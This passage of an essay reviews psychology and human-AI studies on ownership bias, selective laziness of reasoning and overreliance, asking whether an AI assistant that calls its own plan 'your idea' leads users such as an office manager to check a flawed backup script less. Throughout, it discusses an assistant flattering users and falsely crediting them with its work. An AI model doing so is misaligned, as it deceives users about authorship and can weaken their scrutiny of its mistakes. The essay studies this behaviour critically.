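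Norton and colleagues also tested whether people had to build something themselves to value it more. Pairs of participants bid on their own small Lego set and on their partner's. Those who had built their set bid about twice as much for it as for their partner's. The difference was small enough to be chance among people who received a ready-built set and among those who built a set and then took it apart. People who had to stop before finishing did not show the effect either. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) found that people would pay more for products they had assembled, and its results suggest this is because the products feel like theirs.

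A user who asks for a backup script and receives a finished one is like someone handed a ready-built Lego set, so the IKEA effect gives little reason to think that the words "your idea" would make them overrate it. Many users do more than this. They describe their systems, reject a draft and get the script running, and might overrate the plan as a result. But they would have done that work whether the assistant called the plan "your idea" or "my suggestion", so false credit would not be the cause.

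The evidence is mixed on whether people must physically have something to value it more. *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect* separated physically having an object from officially owning it. Having the object raised the value people put on it, apparently by making it feel like theirs, but official ownership alone did not. In the haiku and painting experiments, being told that a work's chance of winning was theirs was enough to make people ask for more. However, they stood to win real money, which people don't when an assistant compliments them. Of all these experiments, only Gregg and colleagues' changed people's judgements through wording alone, and the effect was small.

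### Do designers favour their own ideas?

Engineers often have to choose between their own ideas and their colleagues', which is closer to the office manager's situation than pricing a poem is. Preferring one's own ideas to equally good ones from other people is called ownership bias. In *The Effects of Gender and Idea Goodness on Ownership Bias*, Toh, Strohmetz and Miller (2016) looked for it in 110 first-year engineering students working in teams of three or four. The students spent 20 minutes sketching ideas for a product such as a milk frother. Two days later, each student reviewed all of the team's unsigned sketches, including their own, and marked each one as worth considering or not.

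Across 2,517 judgements, students were no more likely to select their own ideas than their team-mates' (p = 0.94). Men selected 62.8% of their own ideas and 59.6% of their team-mates', while women selected 55.9% of their own and 64.3% of their team-mates'. This gender difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the evidence for it is weak, because only 32 of the students were women and a model that included ownership, gender and their interaction did not predict selections significantly better than chance (p = 0.15).

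Toh and colleagues also asked whether the bias depended on how good an idea was. They scored each idea by how many of its creator's team-mates had selected it and how confident they were. Students selected 53.7% of their own low-scoring ideas and 44.3% of their team-mates'. For high-scoring ideas, the figures were 76.7% and 98.1%. Students therefore seemed to favour their own ideas when these were poor and undervalue them when they were good. The abstract reverses this finding, but the results and discussion agree with each other.

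It would be worrying if people were biased mainly towards their own bad ideas, but the scoring could produce this pattern by itself. A student's vote on a team-mate's idea helped to decide whether that idea counted as good, while their vote on their own idea did not. Suppose that students had no bias at all and selected 60% of ideas completely at random, and that an idea counted as good if at least two of its creator's three team-mates had selected it. The results would look like this:

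| Type of idea | Own ideas selected | Team-mates' ideas selected |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as good | 60% | 78% |
| Counted as poor | 60% | 27% |

These invented students also seem to favour their own poor ideas and undervalue their good ones. Real students did not choose at random, and Toh and colleagues' scoring was more complicated than in this example. But a fair test would still need someone outside the team to judge which ideas were good.

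*Is Ownership Bias Bad?* describes a similar study of 45 design professionals from two engineering companies. It examined whether preferring one's own ideas does harm if those ideas really are better. The professionals favoured their own ideas only when the design team judged that the ideas had little or no future value. This suggests that their preference was harmful, but the team again supplied the ratings, so this study may have the same flaw as the student study. Expert raters also scored the ideas for creativity, and the professionals favoured those of their own ideas that the experts rated as useful and elegant but not very creative. That might matter for someone inventing a product, but a small charity's backup plan needs to be useful and doesn't have to be original.

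People can also have good reasons to prefer their own ideas. A designer knows what their own rough sketch was meant to show, which alternatives they ruled out and why, so they may rate it above a colleague's sketch because they know more about it. Someone who has mistaken an AI's idea for their own may be just as confident without this knowledge. The office manager never compared overwriting the old copy with keeping several, so she can't remember a reason for the choice, though she may assume she had one.

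### Which changes do owners accept?

People who feel that an idea is theirs may still listen to criticism of it, but their response seems to depend on the kind of change suggested. In two experiments, Baer and Brown (2012, *Blind in one eye*) found that people who felt ownership were more willing to adopt suggestions that added something and less willing to adopt ones that took something away. In the second experiment, removals seemed to put these people off because the changes felt like a personal loss and caused negative emotions. Larsen's summary for managers, also titled *Blind in One Eye*, describes a test with 102 people. The researchers encouraged a feeling of ownership in half of them and prevented it in the other half, then proposed either three additions or three removals.

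*Let it go!* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2012) reported that people with little invested in an idea were more open to cutting something from it than to adding to it, while people who felt ownership of the idea showed the opposite pattern. Ownership therefore did not make people resist all changes, and an experiment that tested only additions might have concluded that it made them more open-minded.

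Whether ownership stops someone from fixing a flaw could then depend on how a colleague describes the fix. The office manager might agree to add a weekly copy that the nightly script never overwrites. She might resist if the colleague told her to scrap the script and use a commercial backup service, even if that were safer. Owners could also accept additions too quickly, and additions can make a plan worse. An assistant that introduces new material as "building on your insight" is offering the kind of change that owners like.

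Baer and Brown varied how strongly people felt an idea was theirs, not whether they believed they had come up with it. They recorded which suggestions people adopted, but not whether people could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

### Familiarity as a rival explanation

People may also like their own ideas because they have met them before. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. In *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?*, Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch (2023) tested whether it applies to ideas for new products. They first asked 210 employees of a car manufacturer to rate ten ideas. Employees gave higher ratings to ideas they said were more familiar. When they rated one of the ten again soon afterwards, its average score for value rose from 2.59 to 3.57 out of five. There was no control group, so something other than familiarity may have caused part of the increase.

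The third study was an experiment with 283 students. Each student read an idea about bicycles, did unrelated puzzles for a few minutes, and then rated either the same idea or a different one of similar quality. Students who had already seen the idea rated it 0.44 points higher on a seven-point scale, even though they hadn't written it and hadn't been told it was theirs.

Familiarity could explain part of creators' preference for their own work. Buccafusco and Sprigman's painters had known their paintings for much longer than the law students had, and someone who folds a paper crane looks at it more closely than a passer-by does. But familiarity cannot easily explain Gregg and colleagues' result, because both groups read about the same theory and the same facts. Toh and colleagues' students showed no overall preference for their own sketches, even though they had seen those before and had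 not seen their team-mates'.

The problem is worse when people can forget where an idea came from. People more easily mistake a familiar idea for their own, and Greul and colleagues' results suggest that they will also rate it higher. Suppose a survey found that AI users thought better of the AI ideas they wrongly claimed as their own. Familiarity could have caused both the mistake and the higher rating, even if believing an idea was theirs had no effect on how they judged it. To rule this out, researchers would have to show everyone the same idea for the same length of time and vary only whose idea they say it is.

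### Why a higher rating does not show weaker checking

If it recorded only ratings, even an experiment like that would not show whether people put less effort into checking. A person can rate a flawed plan higher because they looked less hard for problems, but also because they liked it more to begin with or gave bad news less weight, neither of which is a reduction in effort.

Suppose that two facts count against a plan, and that each is twice as likely to turn up if the plan is flawed as if it is sound. By Bayes' rule, each fact should halve the odds that the plan is sound. Someone who starts at even odds and takes both facts fully into account should end at 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that the plan is sound. Here are three ways in which they could end up at 33% instead:

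| Reviewer (invented figures) | Starting odds that the plan is sound | Use of the two facts | Final belief that it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 to 1 | Finds both and gives them full weight | 20% |
| Favourable from the start | 2 to 1 | Finds both and gives them full weight | 33% |
| Discounts bad news | 1 to 1 | Finds both but treats them as worth only one | 33% |
| Looks less | 1 to 1 | Finds only one | 33% |

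A researcher could not tell the last three reviewers apart from a final rating alone. Gregg and colleagues showed everyone all seven facts, so their participants could not look less. Participants also gave a rating after every fact, which could in principle separate the other two explanations. People who were favourable from the start should have given higher ratings before any bad news arrived, whereas if they were discounting bad news, most of the gap should have appeared afterwards. Jarrett writes that people held on to their "own" theory more stubbornly as the evidence against it grew, which sounds more like discounting.

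Discounting contrary evidence is a failure of scrutiny, even if people read all of it. But participants judged only a theory that the later facts strongly contradicted, not a well-supported one, so the higher ratings could mean either that people become more lenient towards anything they call their own or that they become worse at telling true theories from false ones. To find out which, researchers would have to give people both sound and flawed ideas, let them decide how long to spend on each, and record which flaws they caught. Some have come closer by asking people to judge flawed arguments that they believed were either their own or someone else's.

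## Do people check an argument less closely when they think it is theirs?

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) showed people arguments they had written a few minutes earlier but said that strangers had written them. More than half of the people who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument. They were also better at telling good arguments from bad than they had been when writing them. This is some of the clearest evidence that people check their own reasoning less closely, although the trick changed more than whom the argument was attributed to.

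### An argument handed back as a stranger's

In the first experiment, 237 people in the US solved five short logic problems online, each a syllogism with one premise left unstated. In an invented problem of the same kind, a charity's files include letters, and none of the letters has a backup. What can you say for certain about the files? The choices are that all have backups, none do, some do, some do not, or nothing is certain. The right answer is that some do not, because letters are files (the unstated premise). But "nothing is certain" is tempting because the problem gives no information about the other files.

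For someone who chose that tempting answer, the experiment would have gone like this:

1. She picks "nothing is certain" and writes her reason: "We only know about the letters."
2. All five problems come back. Each time, the screen reminds her of her answer and shows a different answer with an argument for it, supposedly from another participant. She can switch if the argument persuades her.
3. On the fourth problem, the reminder is false. It tells her that she answered "some do not". The other participant's answer is now "nothing is certain", with the argument "We only know about the letters."
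4. She either keeps the answer she never gave or accepts her own argument.
5. At the end, the researchers describe the trick and ask whether she noticed it.

People who had solved the fourth problem correctly saw the most common wrong answer labelled as their own and their correct answer labelled as a stranger's.

Trouche and colleagues excluded the 53% who said they had noticed, along with three people who switched to a third answer. Of the remaining 108 people, 60 (56%) rejected their own argument. The rejection rate was 66% (42 of 64) among people whose argument was for an invalid answer and 41% (18 of 44) among those whose argument was for a valid one.

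This experiment could not show how critical people had been when they first wrote their arguments, because someone might get the right answer by intuition and then add a reason without examining it. In a second experiment, with 174 new people, Trouche and colleagues therefore asked for a fast, intuitive answer first. Participants then wrote an argument for that answer and could change it if they wished. After that came the same trick as before, and this time 46% said they had noticed. The 86 people left in the analysis behaved as follows on the problem with the swap:

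| Stage | Invalid answers rejected | Valid answers rejected | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an argument for their own quick answer | 20% | 24% | 43% |
| Judging that argument as a stranger's | 69% | 43% | 64% |

Overall, 50 of these 86 participants (58%) rejected their own argument when they thought a stranger had written it. Their accuracy had already fallen from 53% when they answered quickly to 43% after they gave reasons. According to the article's discussion section, people rejected only 5% of invalid answers while writing, but the figure in the results section is 17% for all participants and 20% for these 86.

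### Harsher, or better at telling good from bad?

People might reject more of a stranger's arguments simply because they are harsher with strangers. If so, d′ should stay the same. With invalid answers as the flawed items and valid ones as the sound items, d′ in the second experiment comes to:

- writing an argument: z(0.20) − z(0.24) = −0.842 + 0.706 ≈ −0.14
- judging it as a stranger's: z(0.69) − z(0.43) = 0.496 + 0.176 ≈ 0.67

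While writing, people did no better than if they had decided at random which answers to change (d′ = −0.14). When the same arguments were presented as a stranger's, they could tell valid from invalid to some extent, rejecting 69% of the invalid arguments and 43% of the valid ones. If they had only become harsher, with d′ unchanged, they would have rejected about 74% of the valid ones. In the first experiment, d′ for the judging stage was similar, at 0.64.

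The raw rejection rates are hard to compare because people had to change their answer to reject an argument while writing it, but only had to keep the answer shown as theirs to reject a stranger's. Someone who always kept that answer would look very lenient at the first stage and very harsh at the second. This habit affects valid and invalid answers alike, so it cannot easily explain the rise in d′.

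Seeing a second answer might explain part of this result. At the judging stage, one of the two answers on the screen was always right. The woman who had written "nothing is certain" now saw "some do not" presented as her own answer, and she might have recognised it as correct without thinking much about the argument against it. Nobody had pointed her to the right answer while she was writing. A user whose assistant calls its plan "your idea" usually sees no better plan beside it, so they don't get this help.

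The size of the gain is also uncertain because each of the 86 people contributed only one problem. A rough calculation that treats the two stages as independent gives a gain in d′ of 0.81, with a 95% interval from about zero to 1.6. Even at the judging stage, when the arguments were presented as a stranger's, people accepted almost a third of the invalid ones and rejected more than two fifths of the valid ones.

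### The people who noticed

About half the participants noticed the swap. Those who had answered correctly noticed more often than those who had answered wrongly, by 64% to 41% in the first experiment and 61% to 30% in the second. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2015), in a post also called *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, suggests that some of those who missed the swap were paying little attention to the problems or to their own answers.

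The second experiment gives this some support. In it, 23 participants changed their quick answer to the problem while writing an argument for it. Of those, 19 were among the 86 who later missed the swap, and only about 4 were among the 78 who noticed it. So the people kept in the analysis, who had missed the swap, were less settled in their answers than the people Trouche and colleagues excluded for noticing it.

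This could have distorted the result in either direction. People who were partly guessing would write poor arguments and might not examine them until prompted, which would exaggerate the contrast between the two stages. But people who had the right answer and still missed the swap were probably not very sure of their answer, so they would have given it up more readily than the excluded people. This would make participants look less discerning in the judging stage than they should.

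To make sure the remaining participants had missed the swap, Trouche and colleagues excluded everyone who said they had noticed it, even though only 32% of those people in the first experiment and 40% in the second could say which of the five problems it was. They also told half the participants in the second experiment that they would be paid whatever they said about the swap. This made no difference to how many reported it, so fear of losing payment was probably not keeping people quiet. No direct replication appears to have been published.

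### Did authorship matter, or disagreement?

The swap gave people a stranger's argument to judge, but it also gave them a different answer to defend. While writing, they agreed with the argument's conclusion. While judging, they believed they had reached a different one. Authorship and agreement therefore changed together:

| | Agrees with the conclusion | Believes they gave a different answer |
|---|---|---|
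| Thinks the argument is their own | Writing stage | Not tested |
| Thinks it is someone else's | Not tested | Judging stage |

Disagreement might explain the whole difference. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier research on belief bias, which found that when people agreed with a conclusion, they accepted more arguments for it and were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. In their account, people examine any argument superficially if they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. If so, people are less critical of their own arguments mainly because they nearly always agree with them.

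A user who is given false credit changes rows in the table but stays in the left-hand column. The office manager had already said the backup plan sounded sensible when the assistant called it her idea. If agreement makes people lenient, she would have been just as lenient had the assistant called it "my suggestion", and the false credit would have done little harm.

Telling someone that a plan is her idea could matter more if she hasn't yet made up her mind. She may assume that she favours it and start looking for reasons to support it. The wording could also matter if she has doubts, because "your idea" implies that she has already weighed the plan and approved it. In both cases, false credit would weaken her checking by creating agreement that wasn't there before.

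Another difference is that Trouche and colleagues disguised people's own arguments as someone else's, whereas false credit disguises someone else's idea as the user's own. People may be especially wary of anonymous strangers on the internet. If so, attributing an argument to a stranger would raise scrutiny above its usual level, but believing an idea was their own might not lower it. Gregg and colleagues checked for this with a theory that belonged to nobody, but Trouche and colleagues had no such comparison.

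The swap did give some people a kind of false credit, though. In the first experiment, 44 people who had solved the problem were told that they had given a wrong answer. After reading the argument for the right answer, 26 of them dropped the wrong one and 18 kept it. So most people did not keep a mistake just because it was presented as theirs. But they had just read a sound argument against it, which they had written themselves, while the office manager would have seen nothing that counted against her plan. The experiment also can't show whether the false credit made anyone slower to drop the wrong answer, because no comparison group saw the same answer under another person's name.

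### Why people might be lazy with their own arguments

Trouche and colleagues explain their results with the argumentative theory of reasoning, which Mercier and Sperber set out in *Why do humans reason?* According to the theory, the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate other people's arguments, not to help individuals reach better beliefs and decisions, as most people assume.

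The argumentative theory predicts that people will be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, and demanding but objective when they evaluate other people's, especially if they disagree. *The Argumentative Theory* (Mercier, 2016), a review of the evidence, gives the example of a couple choosing between flats in Soho and Brooklyn. Martin argues for Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter. He could first try to foresee all of Sarah's objections, such as that her own commute would be longer, or at rush hour, or through unpleasant parts of the city. But it is less work to give the first argument that comes to mind and answer whichever objection she raises. Sarah has to be more careful, because a bad argument could lead her to accept the wrong flat. She should also be open to a good argument, or she will miss the better flat when Martin is right.

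Being lazy about checking your own argument is reasonable if somebody else will criticise it. Mercier writes that when people reason alone about something they already feel sure of, they mostly find support for their first intuition and don't check whether it is sound. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5, and thinking longer on their own rarely corrects them. Discussion can work better than reasoning alone. In an experiment by Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the diffusion of counter-intuitive beliefs*, the counterintuitive right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

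Talking to somebody who agrees is not much better than thinking alone. Mercier's review describes how people who share an opinion pile up arguments for it without examining them, and may end up holding it more strongly. The same could happen between a user and an assistant that builds on everything the user says. Like Martin, the office manager may put off thinking about objections until someone raises one, and a flattering assistant never raises one. The danger comes from the lack of opposition, so it would remain even if the assistant called every idea its own.

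Critics of the theory have questioned whether people judge other people's arguments as well as it claims. Some of the evidence for that claim comes from persuasion research, in which strong arguments change people's minds more than weak ones do. A commentary on spontaneous inferences, printed just before Weber and Johnson's *Query theory*, calls this reasoning "completely circular". Persuasion researchers have no independent standard for a strong argument. They test arguments on people beforehand and label the ones those people find convincing as strong, so it is not surprising that other people find them convincing too.

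The objection is a good one, and it limits the scope of the theory's claims. It does not apply to Trouche and colleagues' experiments, because logic settles which answer to a syllogism is valid, whatever anyone thinks of it. It does not apply to the bat-and-ball problem either. But whether a small charity should pay for a commercial backup service is a matter of judgement, and there is much less evidence that people evaluate arguments about such questions well, even when the arguments come from someone they disagree with.

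Researchers also disagree about what reasoning is for. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, hold, as their title indicates, that reasoning serves deliberation even though it grew out of dialogue and still has that form. If they are right, lazy arguments are a failure of reasoning rather than a sensible way to save effort. But people could be lax with conclusions they like under either view, so the worry about false credit does not depend on which view is correct.

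Later work from the same research group suggests that an argument's source matters less than one might expect. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's standing will affect how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but that with the same effort, people will reach much the same verdict whoever the speaker is. They compare this to a mathematical proof, which should convince a competent audience even if it comes from a scoundrel. When Trouche, Shao and Mercier gave people equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, the source did not seem to affect how people evaluated them. If people treat themselves as one more trusted source, they might spend less time on an idea they think is theirs without being any worse at judging the parts they do examine. However, nobody in that test thought the arguments were their own.

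### When only the name on the idea changes

To separate authorship from disagreement, researchers need to present the same idea as coming from different people, without giving participants a rival answer. Cowley and Byrne (2005) did this in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth* with the 2-4-6 task, a puzzle from 1960. The experimenter has a rule in mind that the numbers 2-4-6 obey. To discover it, participants propose other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter tells them whether each set obeys the rule.

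The real rule is any ascending numbers, but most people guess something like "even numbers ascending in twos" and test it with sets that fit, such as 10-12-14. The experimenter says yes every time, so they become confident. To find out that their guess is too narrow, they have to try a set that breaks it, such as 5-10-15, and get another yes. In the original study, only 21% of people got the rule right at the first attempt.

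Cowley and Byrne gave their 32 participants the same wrong hypothesis about a rule. They told some of them "your hypothesis is even numbers ascending in twos" and told the others that it was the hypothesis of someone called Peter. No participant had come up with the hypothesis or been given a competing one. After testing it, 75% of those told it was their own announced that it was the rule, compared with 38% of those told it was Peter's.

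Like Gregg and colleagues' experiments, this one used only wording to present an idea as the participant's own. It measured how people tested the idea as well as what they concluded. When the hypothesis was described as Peter's, 32% of the tests people ran were deliberate attempts to refute it with a set that broke the pattern, compared with 7% when it was described as their own. If that difference is real, falsely crediting people with an idea makes them look less hard for problems with it.

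But the experiment was very small. The difference in tests could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The difference in conclusions was 12 people out of 16 against 6 out of 16. Cowley and Byrne report p = 0.016 for this difference, which corresponds to a one-sided test, but an exact two-sided test gives about 0.07. The hypothesis was also wrong for everybody, so the result, like Gregg and colleagues', cannot show whether people were harsher in general or better at telling wrong hypotheses from right ones.

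In another of Cowley and Byrne's experiments, 64 people tested a hypothesis they were told was Peter's. Among those given an overly narrow hypothesis, people who knew the real rule aimed 90% of their tests at refuting the hypothesis, compared with 22% for people who did not know the rule. This suggests that knowing an idea is a stranger's has little effect by itself, and that knowing the idea is wrong makes far more difference. *Hypothesis Falsification in the 2-4-6 Number Sequence Test* (Cowley-Cunningham, 2015) also reports that people found it easier to look for refuting evidence when they were competing with an opponent, which fits the idea that people check harder when they have a reason to disagree.

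Schunn and Klahr (1993) measured effort more directly in *Self vs. Other-Generated Hypotheses in Scientific Discovery*. Forty-two students programmed a milk truck in a computer simulation and tried to work out what a mystery key did to its route. All first saw the same example. Eighteen students then heard that the previous participant had concluded that the key made the truck visit a certain house last. The other 24 had to come up with their own first hypothesis, and more than 85% of them chose the same one the first group had been given.

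| | Own first hypothesis | Previous participant's |
|---|---|---|
| Test programs run | 16 | 24.6 |
| Minutes spent | 24.7 | 32.5 |
| Stopped with a wrong answer | 54% | 22% |
| Found the right answer | 25% | 33% |
| Ran out of time | 21% | 44% |

Students who started from someone else's idea worked longer and were less likely to stop with a wrong answer, but they were not reliably more likely to find the right one. Many ran out of time while still unsure. That is an improvement for someone approving a backup plan, because a person who knows she is unsure can ask for help.

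All of the students discarded the first hypothesis early on, so those who started with their own idea were not simply lenient towards it. Many students settled for a later wrong answer, that the key reversed the last few stops, which students in both groups had come up with themselves. Starting from a stranger's idea apparently made people more sceptical of every idea, including their own. Students who started this way also rated their first four hypotheses as less plausible, 42 on average against 57, although the difference for the supplied hypothesis alone was small enough to be chance.

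If something similar happens with AI, an assistant that starts by calling the plan "your idea" might lead the office manager to check the plan, and every later change to it, less closely. But Schunn and Klahr's students really had thought of their first hypothesis, so it is unclear whether falsely telling people that an idea is theirs would have the same effect. The groups were also small, and Schunn and Klahr added students to one of them to even out differences in ability.

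Coming up with an idea may sometimes make people less sure of it. Schunn and Klahr mention experiments by Koehler, who found that people had less confidence in hypotheses they had generated than in ones they were given, apparently because generating a hypothesis made them think of alternatives. A user who gets credit for an AI's idea didn't generate it, and so misses the doubts that come from thinking of alternatives.

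In a larger experiment, *Effects of Hypothesis Generation on Hypothesis Testing in Rule-Discovery Tasks*, 108 psychology students worked on three tasks, starting with their own hypotheses, the experimenter's, other participants' or none. Students tested hypotheses best when the experimenter had supplied them, and significantly worse when the hypotheses were their own or came from other participants. If people simply checked other people's ideas more closely, other participants' hypotheses should have helped too. The experimenter may have supplied better hypotheses, or students may have taken them more seriously.

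### Spotting mistakes in one's own writing

Many writers feel they miss mistakes in their own work that they would catch in anyone else's. Daneman and Stainton (1993) tested this intuition in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, treating it as a question of how familiarity with a text affects proofreading. A writer knows what a sentence is supposed to say and may read that instead of what is on the page. Writing a text also seems to make it feel more familiar than studying it does, which could strengthen the writer's expectations of what it says.

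This kind of blindness comes from having composed the words, so being wrongly credited with them should not produce it. The office manager did not write the backup script, and she does not gain a memory of what each line was meant to say when the assistant calls it hers. If anything, she is more likely to notice errors because the script is new to her. She would be more at risk if she had typed the instructions for her colleagues herself, because she might then read "keep the previous copy" where she had written "replace the previous copy".

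Proofreading also catches a different sort of mistake. A writer who overlooks a missing word would agree it was a mistake as soon as someone pointed it out. But the office manager could read every line of the backup script correctly and still think overwriting the old copy was a sensible way to save space.

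## Do people check more closely when they know an idea came from an AI?

Calling the backup plan "your idea" can at most remove the extra care the office manager would have taken if the AI had called it "my suggestion". The experiments that compared people's own ideas with those of Alex, Peter or an anonymous stranger can't show how much extra care that is, because people may treat an AI differently from a stranger.

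False credit could make some people check more. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, draw on earlier models in which people's reliance on an AI depends on how likely they think it is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A user who believes false credit would judge the idea by her trust in herself instead of her trust in the AI. She will check less if she thinks she knows her charity's systems better than any chatbot does, but if she thinks the assistant knows far more about backups than she does, hearing that the plan was hers ought to make her check more. The average effect therefore depends on how much people trust AI compared with themselves.

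### Discounting advice

People generally give advice less weight than it deserves, which suggests that they would be more critical of an AI's idea than of their own. In the usual experiment, a participant estimates something, reads an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. Suppose she dates an event to 1800, the adviser says 1840, and she settles on 1812. She has moved 30% of the way, which is fairly typical, although moving halfway would usually bring people closer to the truth. Yaniv and Kleinberger named this pattern egocentric discounting in 2000 and explained that people can recall the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's.

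People can favour their own estimate only if they have one, though. Koehler and Harvey (1997), in *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, asked 44 people to date 100 historical events after seeing another person's guess at each. On average, their answers fell 82 to 87 years from the guess they had seen, depending on the version of the task, while people who guessed independently were typically 167 to 184 years apart. So seeing a guess brought people's answers much closer to it, even though it came from a random earlier participant with no special knowledge.

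The office manager is in much the same position, because she came to the chat with a worry and no plan. She has no idea of her own to compare with overwriting the old copy, so egocentric discounting gives her little protection, whether the assistant calls the plan hers or its own. An experienced system administrator who already had a backup plan in mind would probably resist the assistant's version more, but would also be harder to convince that it was their own.

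### What an AI label changes

Researchers have tested how people react to AI authorship by labelling the same piece of work as either a person's or an AI's. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises one such experiment, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

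In another experiment, however, developers who knew that a language model had written some code did more of certain kinds of checking and repaired the code better, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough*. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which probably describes the same experiment, reports that they searched and verified more. If this is typical, an assistant that passes its work off as the user's removes a useful reminder to check it.

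The extra effort may not always achieve much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people reviewed code with planted faults. The code had been written by people before October 2021, so it contained no ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot output. Some reviewers saw certain passages under a header that attributed them to a tool called CodeForgeAI and gave the time and the prompt. Others saw the same passages without the header. As the title indicates, reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not scrutinize it more closely, so time alone would have been a misleading measure of how carefully they checked.

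Doctors also seem to follow advice about equally whether they think it came from an AI or a person. In *Do as AI say*, radiologists and doctors from internal and emergency medicine made diagnoses after reading advice, some of it wrong. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a human. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. The supposed source made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. According to a follow-up study, the radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but this apparently did not help them catch the mistakes.

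In the follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors diagnosed more accurately when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI. They may have checked it more closely, but greater trust in AI would explain the result at least as well, because the advice in this study was correct and doctors could improve by following it more readily.

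*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) also found that people's opinions of AI advice didn't match their use of it. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the two were equally persuasive on everyday moral dilemmas. In another study in the paper, a model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, although absurd ones may have put people off. People who knew they were talking to an AI seem to have accepted its advice unless something was plainly wrong with it, a fairly low standard that might not catch a less obvious flaw like the one in the backup plan.

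A label may matter more to people who doubt their own ability. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 volunteers example uses for an everyday object, such as a tyre, and asked them for a new use. Some of the examples came from ChatGPT, with or without a label saying so. Labels had no overall effect, but they did affect how closely people who considered themselves less creative followed the AI's ideas. People also seemed more willing to borrow from ideas they knew were an AI's when the object was difficult, though this finding is tentative because there were only five objects. It fits the idea that people rely on an AI when they trust it more than themselves. Wrongly believing that an AI's idea is their own might make those people more careful.

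No participant in these experiments was told that the work was their own. The experiments compared an AI author with another person, or with no stated author, and mostly found small differences. If people treat an AI's idea much as they treat another person's, the gap Cowley and Byrne found between "your hypothesis" and Peter's might also appear when an AI says "your idea" rather than "my suggestion". But this inference combines two sets of experiments with different tasks, and Cowley and Byrne had only 32 participants.

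### How often people verify what an AI tells them

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) report in *The Decision to Verify* that some users check everything and others check nothing. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers each participant saw were wrong. People could question the chatbot, click a web search button or go to any other site. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

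Eighty-two people opened at least one website that was not an AI tool for every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether people looked elsewhere (p = 0.92). People looked elsewhere less if they trusted chatbots more, and they looked elsewhere more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

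The 63 people who never checked the web could hardly have checked less because of false credit. The 82 who always checked had the most room to check less, but they may also have been the least likely to change a settled habit because of two words from an assistant. If so, false credit would mainly affect the 54 who checked some of the time. These proportions probably don't hold outside the experiment, because participants knew they were being tracked, having installed the software themselves, and the search button was right below the chatbot.

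People who opened more ordinary web pages were not more accurate either, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions with confusing search results. Those who consulted a second AI tool were more accurate. People who felt familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong, and were more likely to agree with it. Wrongly crediting users with a plan might have a similar effect if it makes the plan feel familiar.

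The chatbot was warm toward about half the participants, using emojis and opening with "Amazing question!" This warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03), but had no detectable effect on whether they opened other sites. Across right and wrong answers together, its effect on agreement was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). To separate the effect of false credit from that of warmth, researchers would need an equally friendly version of "my suggestion".

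People can know that a machine makes mistakes and still follow it against better evidence. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment from before chatbots were common, in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always accurate.

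The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and only one never did. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was really 94%. But tracking the target kept them busy, and with the aid they still responded correctly to more events overall (88.67 out of 100, compared with 83.68 without it).

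Someone who uses an AI to save time may be in a similar position to those students. The office manager could know that assistants make mistakes and still approve the script because she has a fundraising dinner to organise. In that case, telling her that the plan was the assistant's would change little.

Nobody has established how much less people check an AI's advice than they would check other sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* concludes that this evidence is still missing for the AI advisers that companies and public bodies offer. Yazan and colleagues cite two earlier studies with different results. In one, people with an AI looked up fewer facts when answering medical questions, and did worse. In the other, chatbot users visited fewer websites than people using a search engine but performed no worse.

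Records of AI failures cannot show how often people approve AI work without checking it, or how often they catch a mistake in time. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, and counted an entry as overreliance only if all three agreed. Overreliance incidents became more common between 2015 and 2025 and remained a substantial share of the total. But the database includes only failures that somebody reported.

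### The case that owners check more

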